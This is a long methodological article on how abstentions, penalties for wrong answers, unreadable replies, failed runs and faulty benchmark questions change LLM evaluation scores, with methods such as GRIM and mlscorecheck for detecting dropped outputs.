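The check reduced wrong answers by one-third to two-thirds, but accuracy also fell for every model. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check.

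Dropping abstentions from the score would solve this problem, and GPT-5's accuracy on attempted questions did rise from about 53% to 75% with the check. But a model could reach 100% on this measure by answering a single easy question and declining the rest. For this reason, *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports coverage together with the risk of error and does not treat lower coverage as a failure in itself. SimpleQA's F-score is meant to balance the two. Calculated from the same figures, the F-score rises with the check for GPT-5, falls for Grok 4, and barely changes for the other two models.

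Kalai and colleagues instead propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the prompt, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer costs L points and an abstention scores zero, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − L(1 − p) on average. This is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). A penalty of one point makes guessing worthwhile above 50%, and a penalty of three points above 75%. Scoring rules can be compared by this threshold:

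| Scoring rule | A guess helps if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, with abstentions counted as wrong | 0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | The model's current accuracy on those questions |
| SimpleQA's F-score | Half the current F-score |
| One point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer | 50% |
| One point for a right answer, minus three for a wrong answer | 75% |
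| Hallucination rate over all questions | Never |

The last row shows why a hallucination rate needs an accuracy figure beside it. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience Index addresses this by rewarding right answers, penalizing wrong ones and giving no penalty for refusing. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, its broader Intelligence Index counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately, with weights of 10% and 5%. For a hypothetical model that answers half of the questions correctly, answers a quarter wrongly and declines the rest, a guess raises the expected score under these weights only if it is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

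Penalizing confident errors can change results greatly. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) adapted 12 benchmarks to a rule that scores an abstention higher than a confident error. The best of six models scored 0.19 on its strongest benchmark, where its accuracy was 0.678. On half of the benchmarks, every model scored below zero.

Telling a model the scoring rule also changes its behavior. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the SimpleQA questions by default. When the prompt told it never to abstain, its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46%, so its original accuracy had understated what it knew. With a stated penalty of one point, the consistency check improved the scores of all four models. Without a penalty, the check still added one or two points, but this was because the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer,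 not because it abstained.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that an open rubric makes a test less like ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a wrong answer would be. Someone also has to choose the penalty, and the right one depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym.

Both the penalty and whether the model knows about it can affect a ranking. GPT-5 was 12 percentage points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 on the unmodified questions. When Kalai and colleagues scored those same answers with a penalty of one point, Claude led 0.07 to 0.05. When they asked the same questions with the penalty stated in the prompt, GPT-5 led again, 0.18 to 0.14. These results are weak evidence about which model is better, because they did not design the experiment to compare models.

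## How much do unreadable answers and failed runs move scores, and when is it right to leave them out?

Some cases are missing from scores because a program can't read the answer or because the run fails. In studies from 2026, their effect on scores ranges from less than a point to about 30 points. Counting them all as wrong prevents inflation, but it can lower a model's score for errors the model didn't cause, so there are good arguments for leaving some out.

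### From half a point to thirty points

Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the government subsidizes. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein lists unreadable replies but leaves them out of the scores. There were only six among 7,952 planned answers, including three in the unaided test, which supplies the main score. Counting those three as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score from 82.2% to 81.0% and Claude Sonnet 5.5's score of 74.3% by 0.6 points.

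Both changes are well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 74.9% to 87.8%. But dropping a single reply can create an apparent lead. The published percentages imply that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each answered 101 of the same 137 questions correctly. Sonnet's score is 0.6 points higher only because one of its replies was unreadable and was dropped, leaving a denominator of 136. That reply contained an answer and then a corrected version, but the program was designed to read only one.

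Older and smaller models fail more often. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, audited a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that researchers use to test whether a program can sort documents into 16 types, such as letters and invoices. Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave no readable label for 2,771 of 38,377 documents (7.2%), while gpt-oss-20b failed on only nine. Removing the failures raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points but did not change the ranking of the prompts they tested on it. It matters more when comparing the two models, because it raises Mistral's score and barely changes gpt-oss-20b's. Because the gain is proportional to the score, a rise of only three points also implies that Mistral labeled fewer than half of the remaining documents correctly.

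*BERT-as-a-Judge*, which covers 36 open models and 15 benchmarks, reports the largest effects. The researchers told each model to finish with "Final answer:" and used a parser to find that phrase. On math problems without answer choices, the parser found no answer in more than 60% of replies from Llama-3 70B and about 20% of those from Qwen-3 32B. On questions about a given passage, it almost always found an answer in replies from Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models.

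To measure how much this lowered scores, the researchers had a language model judge whether each reply was right, whatever its format. Its verdicts agreed with those of human graders 97.5% of the time. Compared with these verdicts, the automatic scores were too low. In some cases the parser found no answer. In others it found one, but the program failed to match it with the reference, often because the tested model had written more than the reference contained.

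| Model and task | Points lost to unreadable replies | Points lost to failed matches | Average change in rank among 36 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, math | 29.0 | 1.4 | Down 13.3 places |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 0.5 | 23.3 | Down 17.6 places |
| Gemma-3 4B, questions about a passage | 0.0 | 30.8 | Down 1.5 places |

Llama-3 70B lost 29 points on math because the parser missed right answers. More than 60% of its replies were unreadable, so a little under half of those must have contained a right answer. Scoring them all as wrong made the score much too low, but scoring them all as right would have made it too high by at least as much.

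Excluding unreadable replies would barely change the other two models' scores, because the parser found an answer in their replies. Gemma-3 4B lost the most points but barely moved in the ranking, because most models lost a similar amount on those questions. A scoring fault distorts a ranking most when it affects some models much more than others.

### When the scorer is at fault

If a model answers correctly but the scorer misreads the answer, recording a zero adds a false result to the data. This is a strong reason not to count every unreadable reply as wrong, especially when misreading is more common in one experimental condition than another.

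Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four topics, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. As they added examples, their parser failed on more and more of the replies from Llama 3.3 70B. They then wrote a more flexible parser and scored the model with that. F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for the four topics, and unreadable replies earn nothing:

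| Examples in the prompt | Unreadable, original parser | F1, original parser | Unreadable, new parser | F1, new parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0% | 0.907 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0% | 0.635 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 2% | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 2% | 0.781 |

Adding five examples cut the model's F1 by 0.54 with the original parser, but by 0.12 with the new one. The examples still seem to have made the model do worse, but most of the apparent drop came from the scoring.

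Dwivedi and Soni blame the failures on replies that put the topic in a sentence, and their example ends by classifying an article as "World". But the original parser, as they print it, looks for a topic anywhere in the reply and ignores capitalization, so it would have accepted that example. They also capped replies at 20 tokens, which would probably have cut the sentence off before it reached the topic. Something else in their pipeline may have caused the failures, so the study is better evidence that a parser can distort a result than of how it happened.

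*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) studied whether a model repeats a wrong answer that appeared earlier in the conversation. In a side test with a small model, the scorer marked 154 of 400 replies correct when the conversation contained no wrong answer and 0 of 400 when it did. The 38.5-point difference looked like the effect the paper was studying. But every reply marked wrong contained the right answer followed by a citation marker, which the prompt had asked for and the parser treated as part of the answer. With the markers removed, the same parser marked all 800 replies correct, so the earlier wrong answer had changed only how often the model added a citation.

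Dropping the affected replies would not have fixed this experiment. The parser had found an answer in every reply, so none was marked as unreadable. Discarding the affected replies anyway would have left 154 right answers out of 154 in one condition and no replies in the other.

When a faulty scorer misreads some replies, fixing it and rescoring every reply is usually better than excluding the misread ones, since the evaluator normally still has the text. Exclusion makes more sense when the text is lost or when even a person can't tell what the model meant.

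Correcting scoring errors can also inflate results, because evaluators tend to look for errors among the answers marked wrong, and correcting only those can never lower a score. Pagadala and colleagues had an AI system review 12 answers that the scorer had marked wrong. It found that six gave the right number with a unit or description, such as "115 students". Accepting these would have raised the number correct from 24 to 30 out of 36. Because the researchers already knew the results before the review, they kept the original scores and reported the correction separately.

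Repairing a faulty question can also change what it tests. An early version of AusClinBench marked "the entire limb" wrong because the answer key had an underscore between the last two words. Epstein fixed such problems by turning eleven questions into multiple choice and running every model on them again. When he converted the last nine, every model's score rose, by between 0.3 and 4.8 points. He notes that he can't tell from the data how much of the rise came from fairer scoring and how much from the easier task of recognizing an answer in a list.

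### When the infrastructure fails

Leaving out runs that failed because of network errors or other infrastructure problems seems fair, as long as the evaluator can tell these failures apart from the model's own. Pagadala and colleagues also ran two search agents, which look for documents over several rounds before answering. They excluded the 6 of 408 runs that stopped because of infrastructure errors but kept runs in which the agent finished without giving an answer.

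This distinction made a large difference for one agent, which used the model Nemotron. In one condition, the agent started with the passages that contained the answer. It answered correctly in 21 runs, which is 81% of the 26 runs that ended with a readable answer but only 41% of all 51 completed runs. In 19 of the 51, the agent kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and then returned nothing. An evaluator who left these 19 out as technical failures would have raised the agent's score from 41% to 66% (21 of 32).

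Epstein left two models out of AusClinBench. The provider rejected all 284 calls to Gemma 4 31B, so there was nothing to score. Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284, and Epstein decided that any score would rest on a biased selection of questions. That is reasonable, since its accuracy across all 284 calls would have differed by about 24 points depending on whether the empty replies were all counted as wrong or all counted as right. But a model that does return nothing a quarter of the time benefits from being left out of the table, so it matters that he reported the number of empty replies.

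The best-known exclusions of this kind involved SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source Python projects. A model edits the project's code to fix a reported problem, and a program then runs tests on the result. Some tasks don't run reliably on every evaluator's computers, for example because the tests need internet access or incompatible versions of other software. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Anthropic later fixed the problems and used all 500. Epoch AI uses 484 in its own evaluations.

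OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives GPT-5's score as 74.9%. Because the size of the subset is public, a reader can work out the alternatives:

| Treatment of the 23 omitted tasks | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 71.5% |
| Leave them out | 74.9% |
| Count them all as solved | 76.1% |

A rival that solved 73% of all 500 tasks could therefore have been ahead of GPT-5 or behind it. The best published score then rose by six points, from 74.9% to 80.9%, in about six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The 3.4-point drop in the first row is more than half that gain. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, counting the 11 omitted tasks as failures would lower the score by at most 2.2 points.

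The real effect was probably much smaller than these limits. Epoch AI checked the effect of leaving out its 16 tasks using results from another evaluation that had run all 500. GPT-5 mini scored 59.9% there, and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. Runs in that evaluation had solved 11 of the 16, so those 11 weren't impossible. Counting such tasks as failures penalizes a model for the computers it ran on. The bigger problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Epoch AI each used a different subset, so their scores covered different tasks even if the exclusions were fair.

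### When the test question is broken

If a question's answer key is wrong, models that answer correctly are marked wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find such errors without reading thousands of questions. It starts with a table of which models answered which questions correctly. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models with high overall scores should do better on each question than models with low scores. When a question shows the opposite pattern, its key may be wrong or its wording ambiguous, so the method flags it for an expert to read.

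When a method for detecting faulty questions was applied to nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the questions it flagged. Fixing such faults can change rankings substantially when models' scores are close. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a math benchmark, are invalid, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from the third-lowest score to the second-highest after the benchmark was revised. So few questions can cause such a jump only if the models' scores were within a few points of each other.

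Deleting every flagged question without reading it would be a mistake. Even in the best case, 16% of the flagged questions had no confirmed fault. Weaker models had beaten stronger ones on these questions, so removing them automatically would tend to widen the lead of the models already ahead. The method also assumes that a benchmark measures one ability, so it could flag a sound question that calls for a different skill.

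Treating a question as broken because no model can solve it is even riskier. Epoch AI found 85 SWE-bench Verified tasks that none of the five leading systems at the time had solved. It examined 40 of them and judged 14 invalid. At that rate, dropping all 85 would have removed almost two fair but difficult tasks for every broken one.

OpenAI later audited the benchmark more thoroughly. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. Most of these had tests that required unstated details, such as a particular function name, or checked for features that weren't in the task description. These faults affect scores far more than the subsets do. A hypothetical model that solved 400 of the 500 tasks and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 80% on the full set and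 95.7% without them.

That 95.7% could be too high, because the audit covered only tasks that a model often failed. It would miss most tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. Removing only the faults that lower scores biases results upward, even if every removal is justified.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Besides the faulty tests, it found that models had seen some of the tasks or solutions during training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a detail that was missing from the task description and that it had apparently learned from the project's release notes. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but has since estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken as well.

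Correcting a broken question keeps more of the test than deleting it. One AusClinBench question asked how long a teenager who has had acute rheumatic fever should take preventive antibiotics. Epstein had taken the answer from a 2017 review, but the national guideline changed in 2020, so the scorer marked 19 of the 28 models wrong for giving the current rule. He corrected the key and rescored the stored answers, which moved each model's score up or down by 0.7 points.

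### When only the answered questions matter

Some evaluations are meant to measure how good a model's answers are when it gives one. In selective prediction, a system answers only if it is confident enough and passes the other cases to a person or another program. Its performance is described by its coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and its risk, which is the share of those answers that are wrong.

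The two change together. If an evaluator raises the confidence that the system needs before it answers, coverage falls, and risk should fall too if the confidence is informative. A risk–coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. Here are three points on the curve of an invented system that takes a test of 100 questions:

| Questions the system answers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
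|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 it is most confident about | 50% | 2 | 4% |
| The 80 it is most confident about | 80% | 8 | 10% |
| All 100 | 100% | 20 | 20% |

None of these figures is inflated, as long as the author reports the coverage with it. A hospital with enough staff to check half of the cases by hand might choose the first row. The 4% would mislead only if someone presented it as the system's error rate on the whole test.

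AusClinBench allows this kind of comparison because it gives models an explicit way to decline. Kimi K2.6 was right on 61.8% of all questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on 69.3%. But Kimi declined 14.7% of the questions and DeepSeek only 0.7%. On the questions each model answered, Kimi was slightly ahead, at 72.4% to 69.9%. Kimi also gave fewer wrong answers overall (23.5% of all questions against 29.9%). Epstein points out that a product can send a declined question to a human, but not a confident error. For a clinic with someone available to take those questions, Kimi might be the safer choice, although a test of fewer than 140 questions can't establish such a small difference.

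The comparison is also incomplete because it uses one point from each model's curve, at different levels of coverage. DeepSeek might match or beat Kimi's accuracy if it also declined the 15% of questions it was least certain about. A fair comparison would hold coverage constant or show both curves.

This argument can extend to unreadable replies. Software detects them as easily as refusals, so a product could pass them to a person too. The valid-only score would then describe the answers the product delivers automatically, and the coverage would show how much work is left for the person. The argument doesn't apply if the user gets an error message instead.

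### A test for exclusions

The cases above suggest four questions to ask about any exclusion:

- Did the evaluator fix the rule before seeing the results? Someone who decides afterward can choose, even without meaning to, the rule that gives the preferred result.
- Is the rule independent of the model's output? If the model's own behavior decides which cases count, it can remove its failures from the score.
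- Does the rule remove the same cases for every model? If not, the models' scores cover different tests.
- Does the author state the coverage? Without it, readers can't calculate the full-set score or the worst-case bounds.

The question about independence matters most. If an exclusion is independent, the score on the remaining cases can be a fair estimate of performance on the intended test. Otherwise, the score applies only to those cases, as in selective prediction.

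| Exclusion | Fixed in advance? | Independent of the output? | Same cases for every model? | Coverage stated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable replies in AusClinBench | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| SWE-bench Verified tasks that would not run | Unclear | Probably | Only within one evaluator's tests | Yes |
| GSM8K questions that experts found to be invalid | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Declined questions in selective prediction | Yes, if the evaluator sets the threshold first | No, by design | No | Yes, as part of the method |

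By this test, the unreadable replies in AusClinBench and Mistral's unreadable labels in the RVL-CDIP audit should count as wrong in the main score, because the models produced them. Removing Mistral's unreadable labels is a useful check on whether they explain the differences between prompts, but comparisons with other models should use the full-set score. Epstein's practice does little harm, since he reports the numbers and the largest change is 1.2 points.

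The SWE-bench subsets come closer to being independent of the model, because a task that needs internet access fails to run whichever model attempts it. However, different developers removed different tasks. Nobody could have listed the invalid GSM8K questions in advance, because their faults were unknown. An evaluator can still set the procedure in advance, for example by having experts judge each question without knowing which models its removal would help. The test doesn't apply to the citation-marker error, because the right response was to repair the parser.

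Whether it is right to leave out failed outputs also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026) asked whether the eight subject areas of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-written questions, measure separate abilities. They gave 513 of its multiple-choice questions to 37 models, and 8.2% of the replies contained no readable answer, mainly because of empty outputs, failed requests and errors in running the models. They dropped the eight models that gave readable answers to fewer than 95% of the questions, including one that gave none. For the other 29, they counted the few missing answers as wrong.

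This rule fails the test of independence. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gaps to safety filters, rate limits and technical faults, not to question difficulty. But a safety filter reacts to a question's content, and in several of the dropped models the gaps were concentrated in certain subjects. It is also unclear whether they chose the 95% threshold before seeing the coverage figures.

Even so, dropping those models suited the study. Counting missing answers as wrong would have made a model look weak in any subject where they occurred, which could have created false evidence that the subjects measure separate abilities. Dropping models would be much harder to defend on a leaderboard, because a model could avoid a low ranking by failing to answer more than 5% of the questions.

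Sharma and colleagues also repeated the analysis with all 36 models that had given any readable answers, leaving most gaps as missing or filling them with the average for that question. They describe the results as similar, but the share of variation that the subject labels explained rose from 3.5% to 4.3%. The cutoff for evidence of separate abilities was 4.2% in the 29-model analysis. They did not recalculate it for 36 models, so it isn't clear whether 4.3% would exceed the new cutoff.

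They also removed 85 questions that all 29 models got wrong. This made sense for their statistical method, because a question that every model fails can't help distinguish one model from another, but it would inflate an ordinary score. Average accuracy was about 17% on the remaining 428 questions and would be about 14% with the other 85 included. The ranking would stay the same, because every model's score would shrink by the same proportion.

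Which questions count as unsolved depends on which models take the test. When Sharma and colleagues added the seven models with lower coverage, the number of usable questions rose from 428 to 444, so those seven had solved 16 questions that all the others had failed. Epstein had the same problem with an early rule that excluded any question no model could answer. When he added fifteen models, some of them solved questions the original ten had all failed, so those questions returned to the test and counted against the original models. The original models' scores moved by up to about 1.4 points without a retest, though part of that change came from two other questions he repaired at the same time.

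## How can a reader tell that outputs were dropped?

Readers know about most of the exclusions described so far because the researchers disclosed them. When a paper mentions none, what a reader can find out depends on what the researchers published. The paper itself may contain inconsistent numbers. The code shows where the evaluation could drop cases, and the outputs for each case show which cases it dropped.

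Access to the underlying data can help a reader find many more flaws. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) cites Carlisle's 2021 review of medical trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*. Carlisle found flaws in 44% of the trials that came with data on each patient, but in only 2% of the others. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, but such a large gap suggests that many flaws don't show in a paper's summary figures.

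### Counts in the paper

The simplest check is to compare the number of cases in the results with the size of the dataset. If a benchmark has 500 tasks and a footnote shows that only 477 were scored, the score leaves out 23. When a paper gives only the number of right answers and the percentage, a reader can divide the first by the second to get the number of scored cases. For example, 640 right answers and a score of 80% imply 800 scored cases.

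Sample sizes that differ between models are a stronger sign of dropped outputs than one reduced sample size for all models. If the reduced size is the same for every model, the researchers may have removed faulty questions or used a common subset. If it varies by model, they probably excluded each model's failed outputs.

### Is the score a possible fraction?

A reader can sometimes tell from a percentage alone that the denominator is not the one they would assume. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) developed a check of this kind for psychology papers, named for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". If ten people each give a whole-number rating, their average can be 3.4 or 3.5 but not 3.47, because the total must be a whole number. Of the 71 articles that Brown and Heathers could test, 36 contained at least one average that seemed impossible for the stated sample size.

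Accuracy is also an average, of ones and zeros, so the same test applies. Suppose a paper reports 87.1% on a benchmark of 198 questions:

1. Undo the rounding. The exact score is at least 87.05% and less than 87.15%.
2. Multiply both limits by 198. The number of right answers is between 172.36 and 172.56.
3. Look for a whole number in that range. There is none.

A single run of all 198 questions can't produce a score of 87.1% if each answer is marked right or wrong, because 172 right answers give 86.9% and 173 give 87.4%.

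If the evaluator dropped some questions, but no more than 19, only two denominators fit:

| Questions scored | Right answers | Reported score | Score on all 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 162 | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| 194 | 169 | 87.1% | 85.4% |

GRIM can't show which of these is correct, and it can't rule out the possibility that the evaluator excluded nothing. If the evaluator ran all 198 questions twice, 345 right answers out of 396 would also give 87.1%.

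A published standard error can sometimes help narrow down how many questions were scored. For scores of zero and one, the standard error is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)/N, where p is the accuracy and N the number of questions scored. At 87.1% accuracy, it would be about 2.46 percentage points with 186 questions and 2.41 with 194. This works only if the paper reports enough decimal places and uses this formula, and if each question was run once.

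We can check GRIM against real scores from AusClinBench, Epstein's test of Australian clinical rules, because Epstein disclosed that three unreadable replies were dropped. The main test has 137 questions, and no whole number of right answers out of 137 gives the reported 82.2% for Claude Fable 5 or 74.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The largest denominators that fit are 135 for Fable (111 right answers) and 136 for Sonnet (101 right answers). These leave out two replies from Fable and one from Sonnet, which matches the three disclosed.

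GPT-5's published score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, is 74.9%. One run of the full set can't produce that score, because each task is worth 0.2 points. OpenAI did leave out 23 tasks, but one run of the other 477 can't produce 74.9% either, since 357 solved tasks would give 74.8% and 358 would give 75.1%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs, and two runs of either set could produce 74.9%. The mismatch with a single full run therefore doesn't show whether any tasks are missing.

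Passing the test proves little either. A single run of 198 questions can produce only 199 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0 to 100.0, so an arbitrary percentage has about a one-in-five chance of being possible. GRIM would therefore miss roughly a fifth of scores calculated only from valid outputs. Five runs give 990 graded answers, which makes almost every percentage possible. The test stops working at about 100 answers for whole percentages, 1,000 for one decimal place and 10,000 for two. It also doesn't work if answers can earn partial credit.

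*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute in which a critic chose the wrong denominator. A commentary on experiments about human scent applied GRIM as if each participant had given one rating, and several averages looked impossible. The original researchers replied that they had combined two or three ratings per scent, which made some of those averages possible. A reader checking a benchmark score would make the same mistake by overlooking repeated runs.

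The preprint recommends stating the assumptions with the result. In the example above, 87.1% is impossible if the evaluator ran each of the 198 questions once and gave no partial credit. A typing error, an unusual rounding rule or a different version of the dataset could also explain the mismatch. An inconsistent score therefore doesn't prove that the authors excluded anything or meant to deceive anyone, but it is a reason to ask them for their counts.

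### Testing F1 and other scores

GRIM needs a fixed denominator, but the denominator of F1 depends on the model's answers. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) solves this for tasks with two possible labels, such as deciding whether a claim is true, by testing several scores together.

Call the two labels positive and negative. If a test has p positive and n negative cases, only two numbers are unknown: how many positives the model labeled correctly (tp) and how many negatives (tn). Every common score follows from these four numbers. For example:

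- accuracy = (tp + tn) / (p + n)
- recall = tp / p
- F1 = 2tp / (p + tp + n − tn)

A program can try every pair of whole numbers for tp and tn and check whether any pair reproduces all of the reported scores after rounding. If none does, either the scores or the assumed test set must be wrong. To save time, the program can try every value of one unknown and solve for the other.

In a hypothetical example from Fazekas and Kovács, a test has 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative cases, which allows about six million pairs of true-positive and true-negative counts. The reported scores are an accuracy of 0.6801, an F1 of 0.4004 and a negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that were correct) of 0.9401. Only two pairs fit all three scores. If the accuracy were 0.6811, or if the test had 1,100 positive cases, no pair would fit. GRIM alone would be a weak test because about 70%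 of four-decimal accuracies are possible with 7,000 cases. The combined test is much stronger because the same pair must produce all three scores.

The method is available as a free Python package, *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023). It handles 20 scores when they come from one set of counts, but only four when a paper averages the scores of several subsets. One example has 100 positive and 1,000 negative cases, with a recall of 0.81. If a reader enters 110 positive cases instead, the package reports an inconsistency, since 81% of 110 is 89.1, not a whole number. The same inconsistency would appear if an evaluator had dropped ten of 110 positive cases.

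The test is most informative when there are only a few plausible denominators. Fazekas and Kovács had earlier applied it to 100 papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. Each photograph shows a bright disk on a dark rectangle, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside the disk. Those pixels obviously contain no vessels, so counting them raises accuracy. Few papers said whether they counted them. About 30% of the scores fit neither denominator. Each of the others fit exactly one, so the researchers could tell whether those papers had counted the pixels outside the disk. They concluded that the papers' rankings compared scores with different denominators.

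The same method can reveal added cases. One paper on predicting premature births reported scores that are impossible for its dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative records. The scores are possible with 244 positive records, which is how many the dataset had after the researchers added artificial ones. Inconsistencies can also come from how scores are calculated. In a highly cited paper on skin lesions, the scores failed the test because the researchers had used an unusual weighting.

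On a two-label task, a language model can give an unreadable reply that is neither positive nor negative. The formula for F1 holds only if every negative case the model got wrong was labelled positive. If an evaluator counts unreadable replies as wrong but not as positive labels, scores honestly computed on the full set can fail the test.

The best-known count of such inconsistencies, *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (Shepperd, Guo and colleagues, 2019), predates today's language models. It covers 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Of their 2,456 results, 715 lacked enough information to check and 262 were inconsistent, which is 10.7% of all the results and about 15% of those that could be checked.

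That figure is not an error rate for machine learning as a whole, because the papers came from one field and one of them supplied 751 of the results. Shepperd and colleagues used an older tool, DConfusion, which Fazekas and Kovács say can raise false alarms because it doesn't fully account for rounding and averaging. Arithmetic checks can also miss errors, since a wrong number may be consistent with the other reported numbers. Shepperd and colleagues did not identify the causes of the inconsistencies, so it is unknown how many of the 262 involved dropped cases, if any did.

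### Where cases disappear in the code

If the researchers published their code, a reader can look for the steps that remove cases. These are the usual places:

| What to look for | What happens |
|---|---|
| An error handler that moves on to the next case, such as `except: continue` | A failed request leaves no record |
| A command that deletes rows with empty values, such as `dropna` | Unreadable answers disappear before scoring |
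| A merge of the outputs with the answer key that keeps only matching rows | A case with no output, or with an altered identifier, disappears |
| An average that skips empty values, such as `nanmean` | The case stays in the data but leaves the denominator |
| Results stored under a label that is not unique | A later result overwrites an earlier one |
| Error lines in a scorer's log, as with the sentences evalb skips | The score covers only the remaining cases |

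Overwriting is easy to miss because no line of code deletes anything. Thomson and colleagues found this in an experiment where people marked factual errors in texts. The program stored each error under its sentence number, so it kept only the last error in any sentence with several. In their simplified version, which uses made-up basketball reports, four errors become three. A system that often makes two mistakes in one sentence would look more accurate than it is.

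A reader who can run the scoring code can test it without understanding all of it. They can take a file of outputs that scores 80%, blank out a random tenth of the replies and score it again. If the code counts blanks as wrong, the score should fall to about 72%. If the score stays near 80%, the code drops them. The same test works with malformed replies and deleted rows, which the code may handle differently.

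Published code can differ from the code that produced the results. Thomson and colleagues found a script that compared one system's outputs with a copy of those outputs. The researchers who wrote it explained that they had introduced the mistake after the original experiment, while documenting their code.

### What evaluation harnesses do by default

Many papers use an existing harness, so its default settings determine what happens to failures unless the researchers changed them. These defaults differ even between widely used tools.

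By default, Inspect stops at the first error, but researchers can set it to allow a number or share of errors, such as 10% of cases. It then displays a warning about the unscored cases, which a reader of the paper would not see. Another setting, `score_on_error`, scores whatever the model had done before the error. In Inspect's example of four cases with an accuracy of 1/2, scoring one failed case as wrong would lower the accuracy to 1/3.

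Refusals normally count toward the score, but if researchers turn on `fail_on_refusal`, each one becomes an error and drops out of the score if the run continues. A log marked "success" can also contain cases without scores. After a crash, for example, researchers can tell Inspect to record the unfinished cases as errors and close the log. If a scoring program returns nothing for a case, that case is not added to the count of unscored cases. Comparing the number of scored cases with the size of the dataset is therefore safer than relying on an unscored count of zero.

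The open-source lm-evaluation-harness passes failures on to the scorer. According to its *Filters*, a program that extracts answers must return a result for every question, even if that result is an empty string. The sample code in its *Custom Metrics & Filters* gives a score of zero to a reply without a readable number. Some multiple-choice tasks avoid the problem because the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so there is no written reply to misread.

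The default average in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics* is a plain mean. If one value is NaN, the marker for an empty result, the average becomes NaN too, which a researcher is bound to notice. The harness also offers `nanmean`, which ignores empty values, and lets researchers write their own averaging functions. A reader can therefore check which function is set in the task's settings file.

One task can also produce several scores from the same replies. The examples in lm-evaluation-harness's *Scoring & Metrics* include a "strict" row that requires a certain wording and a "flexible" row that does not. A large gap between the two suggests that many replies failed because of their formatting. Comparing one model's strict score with another's flexible score is unfair, even when no cases are missing.

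An older copy of this harness's code, which the user BayesTensor uploaded to Hugging Face, reports a misleading "effective" number of cases for each task. This is the number of cases the run was supposed to cover, not the number scored. If a task's scoring program returned no value for some cases, the denominator would shrink but the reported count would stay the same. Newer versions may differ.

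NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's tool for training and testing AI agents, can also miss dropped outputs when researchers run each task several times. NVIDIA's *Aggregate Metrics* explains that the tool's `missing_count` covers only tasks that finished in at least one run. If an agent attempted 100 tasks four times and the same ten crashed every time, each run would show 90 completed tasks and none missing. The documentation directs users to two other counts, which compare the results with the original list of tasks.

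### Checking the output for each case

Outputs for individual cases are the most direct evidence, because a reader can use them to recompute the score on the full set and on the valid outputs alone. If only the valid-output score matches the published number, the researchers probably dropped the failures. If neither score matches, the published number has some other problem.

Thomson and colleagues discovered one exclusion when they tried to reproduce a paper's figures from the original ratings and got different numbers. Four people had rated each text, and the original researchers had discarded any rating more than one median absolute deviation from the median. This deviation measures how far ratings typically lie from the middle one, and the usual limit is three deviations. In a simplified example, four people rate a sentence's fluency as 0, 1, 1 and 2. The stricter limit discards the 0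 and the 2, so the raters seem to agree perfectly, while the usual limit discards nothing.

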